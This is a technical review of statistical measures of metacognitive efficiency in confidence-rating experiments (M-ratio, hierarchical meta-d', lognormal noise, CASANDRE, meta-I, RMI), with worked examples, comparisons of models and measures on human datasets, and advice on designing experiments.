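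### Pooling across participants

Estimating meta-d' requires many trials, often more than patients or people in brain scanners can complete. The usual analysis fits each person separately and then compares the group averages, which gives a very uncertain estimate as much weight as a precise one.

Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, offers an alternative that fits the whole group at once. It treats each person's M-ratio as a draw from a group distribution:

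log(M-ratio) for person i ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here μ is the group average and σ is how much people differ. On the log scale, an M-ratio of 0.5 is as far below 1 as an M-ratio of 2 is above it. The Bayesian method starts with a broad prior for μ, centred on an M-ratio of 1, and updates it with everyone's rating counts. Fleming chose the prior to cover 167 estimates from earlier experiments. This gives a range of plausible values for the group average and estimates for each person. If someone's data are sparse, the model pulls their estimate towards the group average, and their data have little influence on that average.

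Fleming measured the gain by simulating groups of 20 people, with 20 to 400 trials each and true M-ratios of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Separate fits worked about as well as the pooled method when d' and the cut-offs were moderate. With a low d' or extreme cut-offs, separate fits were often biased when each person had fewer than about 100 trials, and averaging over more people doesn't remove bias. Below about 200 trials per person, the standard test reported far too often that a group's M-ratio differed from its true value. The pooled method kept these false positives under control down to about 50 trials per person.

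The pooled method also recovered M-ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, so it did not succeed mainly because its prior was centred on the right answer. It failed in one case, when d' was high and each person had only about 20 trials, and there all the methods overestimated the M-ratio.

Pooling helps most with questions about groups. To compare two groups, researchers can check whether the plausible range for the difference between the group averages includes zero. They should not run an ordinary t-test on the individual estimates, because the test assumes the estimates are independent, and pooling makes each one depend partly on the others. To find out whether metacognition in one task predicts metacognition in another, they can estimate the correlation within the model, which accounts for the uncertainty in both scores.

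### When the method fails

The M-ratio becomes unusable when d' is near zero, because it divides by d'. Suppose a participant's true d' and meta-d' are both 0.2. With 200 trials, the estimate of d' will typically fall between about −0.15 and 0.55. The M-ratio could then be negative or extremely large, even if the experimenter knew meta-d' exactly. The relative criterion c / d' becomes erratic for the same reason. M-diff at least stays finite. Fleming suggests that a measure of sensitivity such as meta-d' or AUROC2 may be enough to find out whether someone performing close to chance has any metacognition.

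A high d' causes a different problem by making high-confidence errors rare. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 and cut-offs at ±1 makes about 23 such errors in 1,000 trials. In 100 trials it makes about two, divided between two cells of the table, and at least one of those cells will be empty more than half the time. If both are empty on a two-level scale, the fit keeps improving as meta-d' rises without limit. Researchers often add a small number to every cell to prevent this, although HMeta-d doesn't need the correction. Fleming added 0.25 when testing the separate fits, and Barrett and colleagues discuss adding 0.5, which they show is roughly equivalent to a prior belief that the hit and false-alarm rates lie between 5% and 95%. The addition hardly matters with hundreds of trials but can shift the estimate noticeably when there are few.

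Extreme criteria have much the same effect, since they also push rates towards 0 or 1, where a small change in the data produces a large change in z. Barrett and colleagues consider excluding anyone with a rate below 0.05 or above 0.95, including the type 1 rates of the fitted ideal observer. But in simulations with 50 trials per person, this rule made the average meta-d' too low, whereas excluding only people with rates of exactly 0 or 1 made it slightly too high. In an example with 300 trials, neither rule caused much bias, and the stricter one made the estimates less variable.

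The formulas also assume, in effect, that once the observer has answered, confidence comes from a new piece of evidence. This evidence follows a truncated normal distribution, which here is a normal curve centred at plus or minus meta-d'/2 with everything on the wrong side of the criterion cut off. For example, the third observer got 79 clockwise patches wrong, but an ideal observer with a d' of 1 would get 154 wrong. The method takes the spread of confidence across those 154 hypothetical errors and applies it to the 79 real ones.

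When meta-d' equals d', this is mathematically the same as using the original evidence. Otherwise it is a rather odd theory of confidence, which implies that evidence seen after the answer can never favour the other option, and that the strength of the original evidence does not affect confidence among trials with the same stimulus and answer. Even Maniscalco and Lau's simulated observer with noisy confidence broke the first of these rules, because the noise sometimes carried its evidence across the criterion. They had to specify that it would then give the lowest rating. Meta-d' still matched the simulated ratings closely, but that does not guarantee that the M-ratio will stay the same when d' or the cut-offs change.

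Finally, the type 1 task must have two stimulus categories and two answers. True-or-false questions qualify because each statement is either true or false and the participant judges which. Questions with four options do not qualify. Neither do open-ended questions, because a wrong answer could be almost anything and there is no single criterion or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d'. For tasks that do not qualify, Fleming recommends AUROC2, although it does not correct for type 1 performance.

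### M-ratios above 1

The M-ratio can exceed 1 because the ideal observer uses only the evidence behind the type 1 answer, while a participant's confidence can draw on more, particularly if they answer quickly and rate confidence later.

Suppose an observer answers after one glimpse of a patch, with a d' of 1 and no bias, and then gets a second, independent glimpse of equal quality. It cannot change its answer, but it adds the evidence from both glimpses and reports high confidence if the total favours its answer by more than 1 unit. The second glimpse casts doubt on some wrong answers and strengthens the evidence for many right ones. The type 2 hit rate is 0.65 and the false-alarm rate is 0.22. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 and the same false-alarm rate would have a hit rate of only 0.45. The ratings correspond to a meta-d' of about 1.87, and dividing by the d' of 1 gives an M-ratio of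 about 1.87.

Barrett and colleagues also found that meta-d' was above d' in a model where evidence for a stimulus continues to build up after the answer. This held wherever they put the criterion and cut-offs, within a reasonable range. When they let the evidence fade before the confidence rating, meta-d' fell below d'. Fleming lists other sources of extra information, including hunches and knowledge of what else affects one's performance. For instance, a participant who notices that their finger slipped can give a low rating to an answer that their evidence didn't support.

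A high M-ratio may therefore reflect the timing of the experiment more than unusually good self-assessment. Information that a participant gains after answering can also offset a similar amount lost when rating confidence, which hides the loss and leaves an M-ratio close to 1.

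## Measures based on models of confidence or on information theory

An M-ratio below 1 shows that a participant's confidence ratings lost information, but not how. The third observer in the tilt task could have reached its M-ratio of 0.5 by rating at random on about half of the trials. But Shekhar and Rahnev found in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (2023) that an observer that ignores all the evidence against its own answer also has an M-ratio of about 0.5.

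To tell such cases apart, researchers use process models, which describe each step from evidence to confidence rating and where errors enter. They fit a model to the data and use one of its parameters as the score. Of the 17 measures that Rahnev compared, only metacognitive noise and meta-uncertainty come from process models. Measures based on information theory don't specify the process and calculate only how much information the ratings provide about accuracy.

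### Confidence cut-offs that move

Metacognitive noise corrupts confidence but not the type 1 decision. In the simplest version, which Maniscalco and Lau simulated, confidence depends on a noisy copy of the evidence. This is equivalent to shifting all the confidence cut-offs by the same random amount on each trial.

*The nature of metacognitive inefficiency in perceptual decision making* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2020) analysed five datasets with four measures and found that metacognitive ability was worse at higher levels of confidence. This suggests that the outer cut-offs are noisier than the inner ones.

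Their lognormal model has this property. It keeps the type 1 criterion c fixed and lets the confidence cut-offs vary. For a cut-off cᵢ to the right of c,

ln(cᵢ − c) ~ Normal(μᵢ, σ_meta)

and the cut-offs on the left follow the same rule, with the distance measured as c − cᵢ. Here μᵢ sets the typical distance of the cut-off and σ_meta is the metacognitive noise. On any one trial, all the cut-offs on a side move in or out by the same proportion, so they never cross each other or c. The type 1 answer is therefore the same however much they move.

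If σ_meta is 0, the cut-offs stay still and the observer is ideal. If σ_meta is 0.5, a cut-off that is typically 1 unit from c lies between 0.61 and 1.65 units away on about two thirds of trials. A cut-off that is typically 2 units away lies between 1.21 and 3.30, so it moves twice as far. In general,

standard deviation of the distance = mean distance × √(e^(σ_meta²) − 1)

This noise can also account for the third observer. With a d' of 2, a typical cut-off distance of 1.25 and a σ_meta of 1.3, the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are 0.45 and 0.22, the same as before.

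A high σ_meta still has more than one possible cause. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people may be unable to hold their cut-offs steady, or may base their confidence on information the model leaves out. The assumption that c never moves is also doubtful. *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making* confirmed that metacognitive noise grows with distance from the criterion, but also found substantial noise in the type 1 decision itself.

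### Uncertainty about one's own noise

Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, start from a different idea. The same evidence should inspire more confidence when perception is reliable than when it is noisy, so an observer needs to know how noisy its own evidence is. In their model, CASANDRE, the observer divides the strength of the evidence by an estimate of that noise:

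V = |x − c| / σ̂

σ̂ ~ Lognormal(mean σ_d, standard deviation σ_m)

The observer reports high confidence if V exceeds a cut-off. The true noise in the evidence is σ_d, and the observer's estimate of it, σ̂, varies from trial to trial. The spread of this estimate, σ_m, is the meta-uncertainty.

For example, suppose the true noise is 1 and the evidence is 1.5 units from the criterion. An observer that estimates its noise correctly gets a V of 1.5. If it estimates 0.75 on one trial and 1.5 on another, V is 2 on the first and 1 on the second. With a cut-off at 1.5, it would report high confidence on the first trial and low confidence on the second, although the evidence is identical. An observer with a meta-uncertainty of 0 would report the same confidence on both trials.

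CASANDRE and the lognormal model make the same predictions when an experiment has a single level of difficulty. In CASANDRE, V exceeds a cut-off k whenever |x − c| exceeds k × σ̂, so an uncertain estimate of noise has the same effect as a cut-off that varies. Ratings from such an experiment therefore cannot be used to tell whether a participant has unstable cut-offs or is unsure of their own noise. The predictions can differ when an experiment mixes levels of difficulty, because σ̂ then depends on the true noise at each level.

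CASANDRE has the advantage of working for choices that have no correct answer, because it links confidence to how consistently a person would make the same choice again. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* therefore applies it to choices between a lottery and a safe option, where x is the difference between the options' values to the participant. The M-ratio is undefined for these choices because neither option is correct.

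### Forced choices and response times

Other researchers have changed the type 2 task or added response times. In Pascal Mamassian and Vincent de Gardelle's method, participants make two type 1 decisions in a row and then choose the one they think is more likely to be correct. They don't use a rating scale, so a general tendency towards high or low confidence doesn't affect the choice. Confidence efficiency compares these choices with those of an ideal observer that has the same evidence.

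The model behind it has separate parameters for confidence noise, which makes the choices worse, and confidence boost, which is information that did not contribute to the type 1 answer. Estimating the two separately stops one from hiding the other, as can happen in the M-ratio. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* extends the approach to ordinary ratings.

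The v-ratio, which Kobe Desender and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses response times. In the model behind it, evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, which triggers the answer. The average speed of the build-up is the drift rate. Evidence continues to arrive after the answer and determines confidence, and

v-ratio = drift rate after the answer / drift rate before the answer

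The more cautious people are, the further apart they set the boundaries and the more slowly they answer. Desender and colleagues found that telling participants to focus on speed or on accuracy changed their M-ratio but not their v-ratio. Two groups may therefore differ in M-ratio only because one is more cautious.

### Which models fit human ratings

A model's parameter is meaningful as a score only if the model describes how people rate their confidence. In 2023, Shekhar and Rahnev fitted 14 process models to data from three existing experiments. They ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

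| Type 1 task | Participants | Trials each | Difficulty levels | Best of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a grid has more Xs or Os | 59 | 3,350 | 1 | Lognormal noise |
| Tilt of a striped patch | 20 | 2,800 | 3 | Lognormal noise |
| Direction of moving dots | 45 | 1,600 | 8 | Positive evidence |

In the letter task, CASANDRE came second to the lognormal model, 125 AIC points behind. Since the two models make the same predictions at a single difficulty level, this gap probably reflects the fitting procedure. The ideal observer and the model with equal noise at every cut-off were both over 1,000 points behind. The order was similar in the tilt task, although the lognormal model's lead over the visibility model was not statistically significant.

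The ranking was different for the task with moving dots. The positive evidence model, in which confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer, ranked first, although it had been among the worst three in the other two tasks. The lognormal model fell to sixth.

The likely reason is how confidence changed with difficulty. If confidence is the distance of the evidence from the criterion, errors on easy trials should have low confidence, because the evidence has usually only just crossed to the wrong side. As trials get easier, confidence should therefore rise for correct answers and fall for errors, which is called the folded-X pattern. The tilt data showed this pattern, but in the dot data confidence rose for errors too. An observer that ignores contrary evidence behaves this way, since a clearer stimulus makes it more confident whether or not it is right. Xue, Fung and Rahnev,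 in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, found that such violations appear when experimenters make trials easier by making the stimulus more reliable, but not when they do so by moving it further from the boundary between the two categories.

The visibility model was the only one of the 14 that reproduced both patterns. In this model, confidence depends partly on the evidence and partly on how clear the stimulus is compared with the average trial. Shekhar and Rahnev combined it with lognormal noise. The new model beat the positive evidence model by 215 points on the dots and was not significantly worse than the lognormal model on the tilt task. They designed this combination after seeing how the other models performed on the same data, so it still needs a test on new experiments.

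Adding lognormal noise to the ideal observer significantly improved the fit for only 54% of participants, on average across the three experiments. An M-ratio above 1 did not reliably indicate that someone had used evidence that arrived after the answer. A model with such evidence was no better than the ideal observer for any of the 12 people with M-ratios above 1 in the first two tasks, but it was better for 15 of the 27 in the third.

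The comparison put models like the one behind the v-ratio at a disadvantage because it left out response times. It also depended on having thousands of trials per person. When Shekhar and Rahnev simulated data from each model and tried to identify which model had generated it, they did best with the tilt design, and several models were hard to identify with only one difficulty level. A study with a few hundred trials could estimate σ_meta but would have little chance of showing that the lognormal model was the right one.

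### Confidence in bits

Metacognitive information avoids choosing a model. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. If an answer is correct with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pure guess between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain to be right has an entropy of 0. Metacognitive information is

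meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct given confidence)

The first term is the entropy before seeing the rating. The second is the average entropy after seeing it, weighted by how often each rating occurs.

The ideal observer with a d' of 2 and cut-offs at ±1 gets 84% of its answers right, so H(correct) is 0.631 bits. It reports high confidence on 52% of trials and is right on 96% of those, which leaves 0.258 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. On the other 48% it is right 72% of the time, which leaves 0.862 bits. The weighted average is 0.546 bits, so meta-I is 0.631 − 0.546 = 0.085 bits. For the ideal observer with a d' of 1, the same calculation gives 0.891 − 0.855 = 0.036 bits.

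Values from real data can be of similar size. Dayan calculates 0.094 bits for a participant in the tilt experiment who got 855 of 998 high-contrast patches right, including 415 of the 420 answers given with high confidence.

The third observer's meta-I is 0.023 bits, about a quarter of what an ideal observer with the same d' and cut-offs at ±1 achieves. This fraction is smaller than the observer's M-ratio of 0.5 because information in bits does not increase in proportion to d'.

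Meta-I does not require ratings to be evenly spaced or in order. A participant who used 4 for guesses and 1 for certainty would get the same score as if they had used the scale normally. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, therefore suggest treating meta-I as a measure of the potential for metacognition. It shows that a person's ratings distinguish different chances of being right, but not that the person gives higher ratings to the answers more likely to be right.

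### Normalised forms

Both ideal observers use all their evidence, yet one has more than twice the meta-I of the other, so meta-I measures sensitivity rather than efficiency. Meta-I rises with d' at first but falls back towards 0 at very high d', because when an observer is nearly always right, there is little uncertainty about its accuracy for confidence to reduce.

Researchers have proposed three ways to normalise it:

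meta-I₁ᵣ = meta-I / meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d' and a continuous confidence scale

meta-I₂ᵣ = meta-I / H(correct)

RMI = meta-I / the highest meta-I possible at the same accuracy

Dayan proposed the first two measures. Meyen and colleagues proposed the third, relative metainformation. They prove that, with two equally common stimuli, meta-I is highest when every answer is either a pure guess or certain to be right, and the observer knows which. The maximum is H(correct) − 2 × (1 − accuracy).

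| Measure | d' = 1, cut-offs ±1 | d' = 2, cut-offs ±1 | d' = 2, cut-offs ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| meta-I (bits) | 0.036 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| meta-I₁ᵣ | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| meta-I₂ᵣ | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| RMI | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Only meta-I₁ᵣ gives the two observers nearly the same score when their cut-offs are at ±1. That score is below 1 because two confidence levels capture only part of the information that a continuous scale would. However, meta-I₁ᵣ depends on the same two-distribution model as the M-ratio, so it lacks the main advantage of measuring information. RMI always ranges from 0 to 1, but an ideal observer's RMI still rises with d'.

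The last column shows that all four measures also depend on metacognitive bias. Stricter cut-offs reduce meta-I from 0.085 to 0.035 bits with no change in the evidence, although *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) describes it as free of bias. Meyen and colleagues recommend a continuous scale, which lets the experimenter choose the cut-offs afterwards.

The choice of normalisation matters most when confidence draws on information that the type 1 answer did not use. Dayan simulated an observer with a d' of 1 that received a much more accurate second signal before rating its confidence. Its M-ratio was 4.5 and its meta-I₁ᵣ was 12, because both compare the ratings with its poor type 1 performance. Its meta-I₂ᵣ of 0.7 is easier to interpret, because it means that the ratings removed 70% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct.

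When people combine their answers, their RMI affects how often the group is right. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors and combine their answers in the best possible way, which requires knowing how likely each answer is to be correct. Meyen and colleagues show that the group will be right 78% of the time if each member has an RMI of 0, and 89% if each has an RMI of 1.

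### Small samples and many possible answers

Meta-I is too high on average when there are few trials. Even if ratings are unrelated to accuracy, one rating will usually have a slightly higher proportion of correct answers by luck, and any such difference makes meta-I positive. With k confidence levels and N trials, useless ratings will have an average meta-I of roughly

(k − 1) / (2N × ln 2)

With four confidence levels and 100 trials, the bias is about 0.02 bits, more than half the true value for an ideal observer with a d' of 1. With 1,000 trials, it is about 0.002 bits. Finer confidence scales capture more information but also increase the bias.

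The usual correction is a permutation test. The experimenter shuffles the ratings among the trials, which breaks any link with accuracy, and recalculates meta-I. The average over many shuffles estimates how much chance contributes to the original score, and the experimenter subtracts it. Meyen and colleagues instead simulate new datasets from the observed proportions, then subtract from the original score the average amount by which the simulated scores exceed it. Neither method removes the bias completely, and corrected scores can be negative.

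Meta-I works for tasks where the M-ratio does not. It needs only a confidence rating and a judgment of whether each answer was correct, so a question can have any number of possible answers. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* why the M-ratio fails on open-ended questions. An earlier version of that study had treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli, so both d' and meta-d' came from the same table of confidence and correctness. This forced the M-ratio close to 1 however informative the confidence was. Cacioli replaced it with meta-I₂ᵣ, corrected with 2,000 shuffles.

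That defines a score but doesn't solve the problem of comparing agents with different accuracy. Meta-I₁ᵣ can't be computed for open-ended questions because they have no d', and meta-I₂ᵣ was 0.04 for one ideal observer and 0.13 for the other.

Fitousi argues that meta-I does not readily apply to tasks with several stimuli and answers, and proposes meta-I′, the information that the answer shares with the stimulus and the confidence rating together. But meta-I′ also includes type 1 performance. An observer that gets 84% of two-choice trials right, makes errors equally often for both stimuli, and always gives the same rating has a meta-I of 0 but a meta-I′ of 0.37 bits. For tasks with many possible answers, the original meta-I is the better measure of what confidence adds.

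## How well the measures perform when tested

The examples so far used simulated observers whose evidence followed known distributions. People may behave differently, so we need data from real experiments to see how much a measure depends on accuracy or bias in practice. Two large studies examined this with the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments that recorded confidence. At launch, it held 145 datasets with almost 4 million trials from more than 8,700 people.

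Rahnev used six of these datasets to test 17 measures. Nine already existed: phi, gamma, ΔConf, AUROC2, meta-d', the M-ratio, M-diff, metacognitive noise and meta-uncertainty. Rahnev created the other eight by making a ratio version and a difference version of each of the first four, modelled on the M-ratio and M-diff. For gamma, Rahnev calculated the value expected from an ideal observer with the participant's d' and cut-offs, then divided the observed gamma by it (gamma-ratio) or subtracted it from the observed gamma (gamma-diff).

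| Type 1 task | Participants | Trials each | Used to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a grid has more Xs or Os | 70 | 3,000 over six days | Precision, metacognitive bias, reliability |
| Which of two patches contains stripes | 22 | 1,000 | Precision, metacognitive bias, reliability |
| Tilt of a patch, three contrasts | 20 | 2,800 | Difficulty, metacognitive bias, reliability |
| Which of two squares has more dots, 70 difficulty levels | 466 | 210 | Difficulty |
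| Which of two squares has more dots, staircase | 484 | 210 | Difficulty |
| Tilt of a patch, varied rewards and frequencies | 10 | 4,900 | Response bias |

Rahnev left out people with accuracy below 60% or above 95%, and those who gave the same answer or rating on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. The results therefore describe the measures under fairly good conditions. They also cover only perceptual tasks with two possible answers.

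### Corrupting the ratings

A valid measure should fall when confidence becomes less informative. To test this, Rahnev went through each set of trials in order, lowering the confidence rating by one point after a correct answer and raising it by one point after an error. Ratings already at the end of the scale were left alone. Rahnev stopped after changing 2, 4 or 6% of the trials. The type 1 answers did not change, so d' stayed the same.

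In the letter task, average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and then 0.72 as more ratings were changed. The largest change, which moved 6% of the ratings by one point, lowered it by more than a third. All 17 measures fell, and Rahnev concludes that all are valid. This test is easy to pass, since a measure can pass it and still depend heavily on accuracy.

The same method also gives each measure's precision, which is the size of the drop relative to how much the measure normally varies between blocks of trials. Corrupting 2% of the ratings lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials, where it changed only one rating, and by 1.04 in blocks of 400. Sixteen of the measures had similar precision, but meta-uncertainty was little more than half as precise, probably because it is hard to estimate from few trials.

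### The effect of difficulty

Rahnev tested whether the measures depend on type 1 performance by comparing the same people's scores on the easiest and hardest trials. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Positive values mean that people appeared to have better metacognition on easier trials or, in the last column, when their ratings were higher.

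| Measure | Easier trials | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| ΔConf | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gamma-ratio | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| M-diff | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Metacognitive noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The five uncorrected measures all rose steeply on easier trials, as the theory predicts. Dividing by the expected value removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected, so all five ratio measures were lower on easier trials in all three datasets. Subtracting it overcorrected more, and all five difference measures fell significantly on easier trials in every dataset.

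Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains why M-diff (meta-d' − d') fails to remove the effect of task difficulty. Someone who rates at random has a meta-d' of 0 at any difficulty, so their M-diff is −d' and falls as the task gets easier. M-diff also falls for people with better metacognition. Someone whose M-ratio stays at 0.5 has an M-diff of −0.5 when d' is 1 and −1 when d' is 2.

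Guggenmos examined far more experiments than Rahnev, including memory tasks, but compared people rather than difficulty levels. The main analysis covered 1,757 people with at least 400 trials each and a d' above 0.5. Guggenmos calculated d' from one half of each person's trials and metacognitive efficiency from the other half. Otherwise, someone whose d' was too high by chance would also get an M-ratio that was too low, because d' is its denominator, and the two measures would appear negatively related even if they were not.

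With this precaution, M-diff was 0.17 lower and the M-ratio 0.08 lower for each additional unit of d'. The hierarchical M-ratio, which pools information across participants, did worse than the ordinary one, at 0.19 lower per unit. People who are better at a task may really differ in metacognition, so this evidence alone could not show that the M-ratio is at fault. Rahnev's comparison within the same people makes a fault in the measure more likely. The dependence is small, but researchers running a large online study could still mistake it for a real difference between groups.

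### The effects of bias

Rahnev tested whether metacognitive bias affects the measures by recoding the same confidence ratings in two ways, a method that Xue and colleagues developed. On a four-point scale, one version merges 1 with 2, so the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 1, 2 and 3. The other merges 3 with 4, which gives 1, 2, 3 and 3. The second version has higher average confidence for the same trials and answers, so a measure that is free of metacognitive bias should give both versions the same score.

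When confidence was higher, gamma fell and phi rose, as they did for the ideal observer with different cut-offs. The M-ratio also rose, by 0.27 standard deviations, so it can make a confident group look slightly better at metacognition than a cautious one. Metacognitive noise had a bias of similar size in the opposite direction, and gamma-ratio had almost no bias.

A small effect in the table can come from a noisy measure as well as a good one. The effects are differences divided by the standard deviation, so random error makes them smaller by increasing the standard deviation. Rahnev suggests that this may partly explain why meta-uncertainty seems so independent of difficulty.

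The evidence on response bias is much more limited, because experimenters deliberately shifted the type 1 criterion in only one dataset in the collection. Its ten participants judged tilt under seven combinations of rewards and stimulus frequencies. These combinations shifted the participants' criterion considerably, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly. Correlations between the measures and the size of the response bias ranged from −0.04 to 0.21.

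An experiment with ten people and a two-point confidence scale cannot rule out a moderate effect of bias on AUROC2. In theory, an extreme criterion can raise AUROC2 considerably. The experiment suggests only that the more ordinary biases of laboratory participants do not have a large effect.

### Reliable within a session, unreliable across days

A reliable measure gives the same person similar scores when an experimenter repeats it. Split-half reliability is the correlation between participants' scores on odd and even trials. With 100 trials in each half, it was above 0.83 for all 17 measures Rahnev tested, and with 400 it was above 0.96. With 50 trials it averaged only 0.42.

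Test-retest reliability measures how well scores from different days agree. Rahnev could estimate it only for the letter task, in which 70 people completed 500 trials on each of six days. The M-ratio's reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials a day, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400. These figures are intraclass correlations, which, unlike ordinary correlations, also fall if everyone's score shifts between days.

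Both results can be true because odd and even trials come from the same period. Suppose the differences between people's scores have three sources: stable differences with variance S, temporary differences that last for a session with variance T, and random error with variance E. Then

split-half reliability = (S + T) / (S + T + E)

test-retest reliability = S / (S + T + E)

If M-ratios have a reliability of 0.96 within a session and 0.42 between sessions, then 42% of their variance is stable, 54% is temporary and 4% is random error. A person's score would therefore accurately measure how informative their ratings were that day, but poorly predict how informative they would be the next day. The temporary part might come from changes in alertness or in how people judge their confidence. An overall shift towards higher or lower ratings is an unlikely explanation, because average confidence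 had a test-retest reliability above 0.86 even with 50 trials. In *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet also found that about 50 trials were enough to estimate average confidence reliably.

Uncorrected measures were more stable from day to day, and ΔConf had the highest reliability among them, at 0.75. But these measures depend on d', which had a reliability of 0.84, so they may be stable mainly because people's accuracy is stable.

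Guggenmos found much lower split-half reliability than Rahnev. With fewer than 400 trials in each half, M-ratios from the two halves correlated at 0.6 at most. The correlation was about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but the two "sessions" were alternate trials from the same data, so these figures should be compared with Rahnev's split-half figure of 0.83, not the test-retest figure of 0.42.

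Rahnev attributes the gap to the choice of data. Guggenmos included many experiments that mixed conditions or difficulty levels, while Rahnev chose three large datasets and analysed one difficulty level at a time. That may be part of the explanation, but Rahnev's own figures also contain an oddity. If only random error separates the two halves, doubling the number of trials should raise a correlation of 0.42 to

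2 × 0.42 / (1 + 0.42) = 0.59

Rahnev's average instead rose to 0.86, so either the value for 50 trials is too low or the later values are too high. Until someone resolves this, it is safer to plan an experiment around Guggenmos's lower figures, particularly if the experiment mixes conditions.

### Comparing people and comparing conditions

Low test-retest reliability mainly harms studies that correlate metacognition with another trait. The observed correlation is roughly

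observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the M-ratio has a reliability of 0.42 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the thickness of some brain region, which a scanner can measure almost perfectly, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. A study would need about 72 participants instead of 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If both measures are M-ratios, such as one from a visual task and one from a memory task, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.21, and the study will need about 175 people. Failing to find a correlation in a smaller sample is therefore weak evidence that metacognition in the two tasks is unrelated.

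Comparing two conditions within each person avoids most of this problem. If someone does both conditions in one session, the stable and temporary parts of their score affect both and largely cancel out, so the comparison depends mainly on how precisely the score is measured in each condition.

Reliability also depends on how much people differ. If everyone's true M-ratio were between 0.78 and 0.82, even a precise measure would rank them inconsistently from day to day, but it could still detect that a drug lowered everyone's score to 0.6.

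### Tests of newer measures

Much of the debate since 2025 has been about whether to keep the M-ratio as the standard measure. Rahnev concludes that no alternative clearly outperforms it, although measures based on process models should eventually replace it. Metacognitive noise is the most promising candidate.

People's scores on the two process-model measures, metacognitive noise and meta-uncertainty, were barely correlated, with coefficients of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in the three datasets. They should have been closely related, because the two models make the same predictions when there is only one difficulty level, as in these analyses. The near-zero correlations more likely come from the difficulty of estimating the parameters or from the fitting procedures than from the model-based measures capturing something the others miss, as Rahnev suggests they may.

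Other research has questioned the model behind the M-ratio. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) used simulations to show that how observers form their confidence determines whether the M-ratio is independent of accuracy and cut-offs. According to a symposium summary, Manuel Rausch compared the meta-d' model with nine others on 13 datasets and found its performance unsatisfactory. Guggenmos's *Reverse engineering of metacognition* developed a process model whose noise parameters were independent of performance in the experiment used to validate it.

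Tests of information measures on real data are at an earlier stage. Fitousi applied several of these measures to face matching, in which participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, and found that the measures largely agreed. Measures that all depend on accuracy would also correlate, so this agreement does not show that they measure metacognitive efficiency. Guggenmos, who reviewed the paper, objected that it presented the measures as accounting for type 1 performance without explaining the large caveats to that claim.

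Meyen and colleagues tested information measures on simulated experiments of 400 trials, with accuracies from 60% to 90%. With normally distributed evidence, the M-ratio and meta-I₁ᵣ stayed roughly constant as accuracy changed. For an observer whose answers were all either pure guesses or certain, both measures changed with accuracy while RMI stayed close to 1. However, the estimated RMI for such an observer tended to be lower when its accuracy was higher than usual by chance.

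No one can yet rank these measures against the M-ratio on precision, bias and reliability in real data. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen announce a comparison that will use Rahnev's tests.

### Designing an experiment

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparisons within people and at least 400 for studies of individual differences. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 for any study that uses the M-ratio. More trials reduce random error but not day-to-day changes, so a study of stable traits should ideally spread the trials over several sessions.

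The M-ratio is more reliable when the task is fairly easy. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, its reliability was about 0.4 when observers got 60% of answers right and about 0.8 when they got 80% right. Guggenmos suggests aiming for 80% accuracy, and Rahnev suggests a d' above 1, which is roughly 69% accuracy.

Rahnev recommends using a single difficulty level where possible, to avoid the inflated scores that staircases produce. To keep accuracy similar across people as well, researchers can find a suitable level for each person beforehand, although Guggenmos warns that these estimates are imprecise and that people continue to improve with practice. Researchers can also adjust for d' in the analysis, if they calculate d' and the M-ratio from different trials.

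Even with at least 400 trials, 2.4% of people in Guggenmos's sample had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Guggenmos suggests replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1.6 with 1.6. This helps most with fewer than about 600 trials.

Reliability averaged 0.83 in experiments where participants gave their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 in experiments where they rated their confidence afterwards. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to this gap. Single responses also exclude evidence that arrives after the answer, so they are unsuitable for studying how people notice mistakes after answering.

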